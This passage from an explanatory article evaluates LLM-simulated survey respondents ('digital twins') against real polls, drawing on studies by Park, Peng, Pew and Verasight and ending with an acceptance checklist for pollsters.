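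The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Park's team mostly predicted attitudes from a life story and from answers to other attitude questions. They removed questions that overlapped too closely, but participants had still stated the answer to about one question in ten in their interviews and given grounds for inferring about four in ten. Peng's team asked about new and more varied situations, and their profiles consisted largely of personality and reasoning tests. Rich profiles didn't help Park's team either when they predicted choices in games played for real money. The average error was 0.27 of the scale with demographics and 0.29 with the full profile, compared with 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. A rich profile therefore seems to help when it covers the same topics as the question. Park's newer model may also explain part of the difference between the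 studies.

Such profiles are expensive to collect. Park's participants each received $60 for the interview and the accompanying surveys and experiments. A shorter interview might do nearly as well, since randomly deleting 80% of each transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Both sides of this debate have links to commercial interests. Simile, a start-up that grew out of Park's research, has raised $100 million, according to Peng and colleagues.

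### Pollsters' own tests

The Pew Research Center's trial, published on 30 September 2026, also used digital twins. It produced poor overall estimates, exaggerated group differences and near-universal answers. In a separate explanation of its polling, Pew says that studies of AI estimates, including some of its own, find that the estimates understate disagreement. Pew has run such simulations only to learn about them, and doesn't report the results as public opinion.

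Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so benefits if simulations look bad, has published its prompts and its errors on each question. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes Verasight's attempt to build the strongest simulation it could. The researchers took 1,000 people from US Census records, used regressions to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their finances and news source, and had GPT-5.4 estimate how likely each person was to choose each answer.

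The simulation's average error across 16 political questions was 6.6 percentage points per answer option. It was off by 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections and by 2.1 on approval of Donald Trump, about as close as a second poll of 1,000 people would come. It was off by 11.0 points on a budget trade-off and by 12.8 on how much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela. An earlier version, tested on 52 questions on topics from health care to technology, was off by 14.5 points on average.

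Familiarity explains only part of this pattern. The error was 4.6 points on recent military operations against Iran but 8.8 on statehood for Washington, DC, a much older issue. Morris and colleagues argue that the simulation works when party identity largely determines the answer, which fits both results. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told the model to expect 18% to 35% of people to answer "don't know" on less prominent policies, and any mistake in that guess would have made those questions look harder to predict.

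Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because the added personas repeat the same model mistakes. Adding current news to the prompt made the results worse on most questions, since the personas converged on whatever national opinion the news implied. Asking the model to work through each person's party, ideology, past vote, demographics and news habits before answering helped most, cutting the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. This method resembles the third step of Chain-of-Opinion without its value-belief-norm terms.

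Verasight's next test used an event that no model could have been trained on. According to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the company simulated voters in 14 states with GPT-6 Sol and finalized its forecasts five weeks before the November vote.

| Forecast of the margin between the parties | Simulation | Polling averages, same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
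| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Much of the simulation's disadvantage was its larger lean. If we subtract each method's average lean, the remaining error is √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 points for the real respondents. With only 14 races, this difference could be chance. But an election is one of the easiest cases for a simulation, and Verasight had already matched its personas to the 2024 election results. The simulation did worst among young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, for whom the last election is a poor guide.

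### Do simulations exaggerate group differences or shrink them?

Pew found larger differences between groups among simulated respondents than among real ones. But in Verasight's June test, simulated Democrats were less left-leaning than real ones, and simulated Republicans were less right-leaning. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the country as a whole.

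One likely cause is the form of the answer. If each twin has to pick a single option, it will tend to pick the most likely one, as in Simulation A. That would produce both exaggerated gaps and near-universal answers, which is what Pew found. Verasight averaged stated probabilities instead. A persona who is 65% likely to approve of Trump then adds 0.65 to the total rather than 1, so if the model gives cautious probabilities, the parties look more alike. Verasight's November test also used probabilities, and it too got the direction of most group differences right but made them too small.

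Another probable cause is how Verasight assigned its personas' politics. Census records don't include party, so Verasight used separate regressions to predict party, ideology and past vote. This can create too many Democrats who call themselves conservative or voted for Trump. A model will give these personas middling answers, which pulls each party towards the centre while leaving the national total roughly right, as in Simulation B. A twin that takes all its facts from one real person doesn't have this problem. The pattern of errors supports this explanation, because the pull towards 50/50 affected parties but not Black voters, young people or college graduates, whose race, age and education came straight from the Census. Verasight could test the explanation by running the same prompts on people whose party it has recorded.

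*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. The models rarely identified which groups differed most, and giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than the models' answers. Those answers were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

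The kinds of question on which models distort group differences also vary between studies. Ratto found that models erased some group differences in circumstances, such as access to services. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models preserved differences in circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, especially between religious and ethnic groups. A pollster therefore can't correct a simulation by widening or narrowing every gap between groups by a standard amount.

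"Flattening" can also mean understating the variety of opinion within a group. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, who found that models do this. Their finding is compatible with Pew's result. In Simulation A, the gap between Democrats and Republicans is so wide because everyone within each party agrees. Such a simulation would include no Republican with Carol's view of gun sales.

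### What simulations might still be good for

Defenders of simulated respondents can cite *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026), which reports that a team led by researchers at the London School of Economics and New York University compared one commercial platform with seven online sampling services, using 7,755 people in Britain. The simulated results closely matched the human ones. The comparison is also a reminder that human samples differ from each other. However, one platform's success in one country doesn't show that simulation would work as well on other platforms or in other countries.

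A more modest defence is that simulations are a cheap way to test a questionnaire or an experiment before paying for respondents. A simulated run can reveal a missing answer option or a broken instruction. It is a poor guide to how people will react to wording, since models have different response biases. Using it to decide how many people to recruit is dangerous, because the number needed to detect an effect is proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the effect. The best twins in Park and colleagues' experiments overstated effects by a median factor of 4.9, so a researcher who relied on such an estimate would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

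The most promising defence is to combine simulated answers with human ones. Peng and colleagues cite a proposal by Broska, Howes and van Loon to treat models' answers as potentially informative observations alongside people's. In one simple version, a pollster has twins of a large representative panel and surveys a random part of it:

estimate = h̄ + λ(T − t̄)

Here h̄ is the average answer of the people surveyed, t̄ is the average answer of those same people's twins, T is the average answer of all the twins, and λ sets how much weight the twins get. If every twin's answer is too favourable by the same amount, the error cancels in T − t̄. If the twins' answers are useless, the pollster can set λ to zero and keep the ordinary survey result.

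The gain depends on r, the correlation between people and their twins. With many twins and the best choice of λ, a survey of n people is worth

n / (1 − r²)

people. At the average correlation of 0.20 that Peng's team found, 1,000 respondents would be worth 1,042, which is hardly worth the trouble. At 0.60 they would be worth about 1,560. Combining the data is therefore a safe way to use twins, but it saves little money until the twins improve.

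### An acceptance checklist

A pollster can run these checks before relying on a simulation, and should run them again after changing the model, the prompt or the subject. Even an unchanged prompt needs rechecking now and then. Verasight cites a study in which the same prompt gave different results over three months.

1. Write down what the simulation is for and the largest error that would be tolerable. Predicting Carol's answer, estimating the national figure and comparing Republicans with Democrats are separate uses, and each needs its own test. *Necessary for What?* proposes an audit of this kind on questions that a survey organisation has already asked.
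2. Test it on at least a few dozen questions that real people answered after the model's training ended. Mix familiar questions with unfamiliar ones and report the errors separately.
3. Make sure the human answers come from humans. The Pew Research Center warns that someone could use AI to complete large numbers of paid opt-in surveys.
4. Compare the simulation with the survey average, a demographic persona and, where the data allow, a regression. If it can't beat giving every group the same average answer, don't publish its group results.
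5. For each important group, compare the simulated and real gaps with the rest of the population, checking both direction and size.
6. Compare the standard deviations, and look at every question on which more than 95% of simulated people agree.
7. Change one demographic fact at a time and see whether the answers move as much as they do between otherwise similar people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that models react to every demographic field they receive, including in ways that human data don't support.
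8. Accept the simulation only for the uses it passed. Label the results as simulated, and publish the model, prompts and errors with them. The American Association for Public Opinion Research developed a disclosure tool alongside Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues' *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026).
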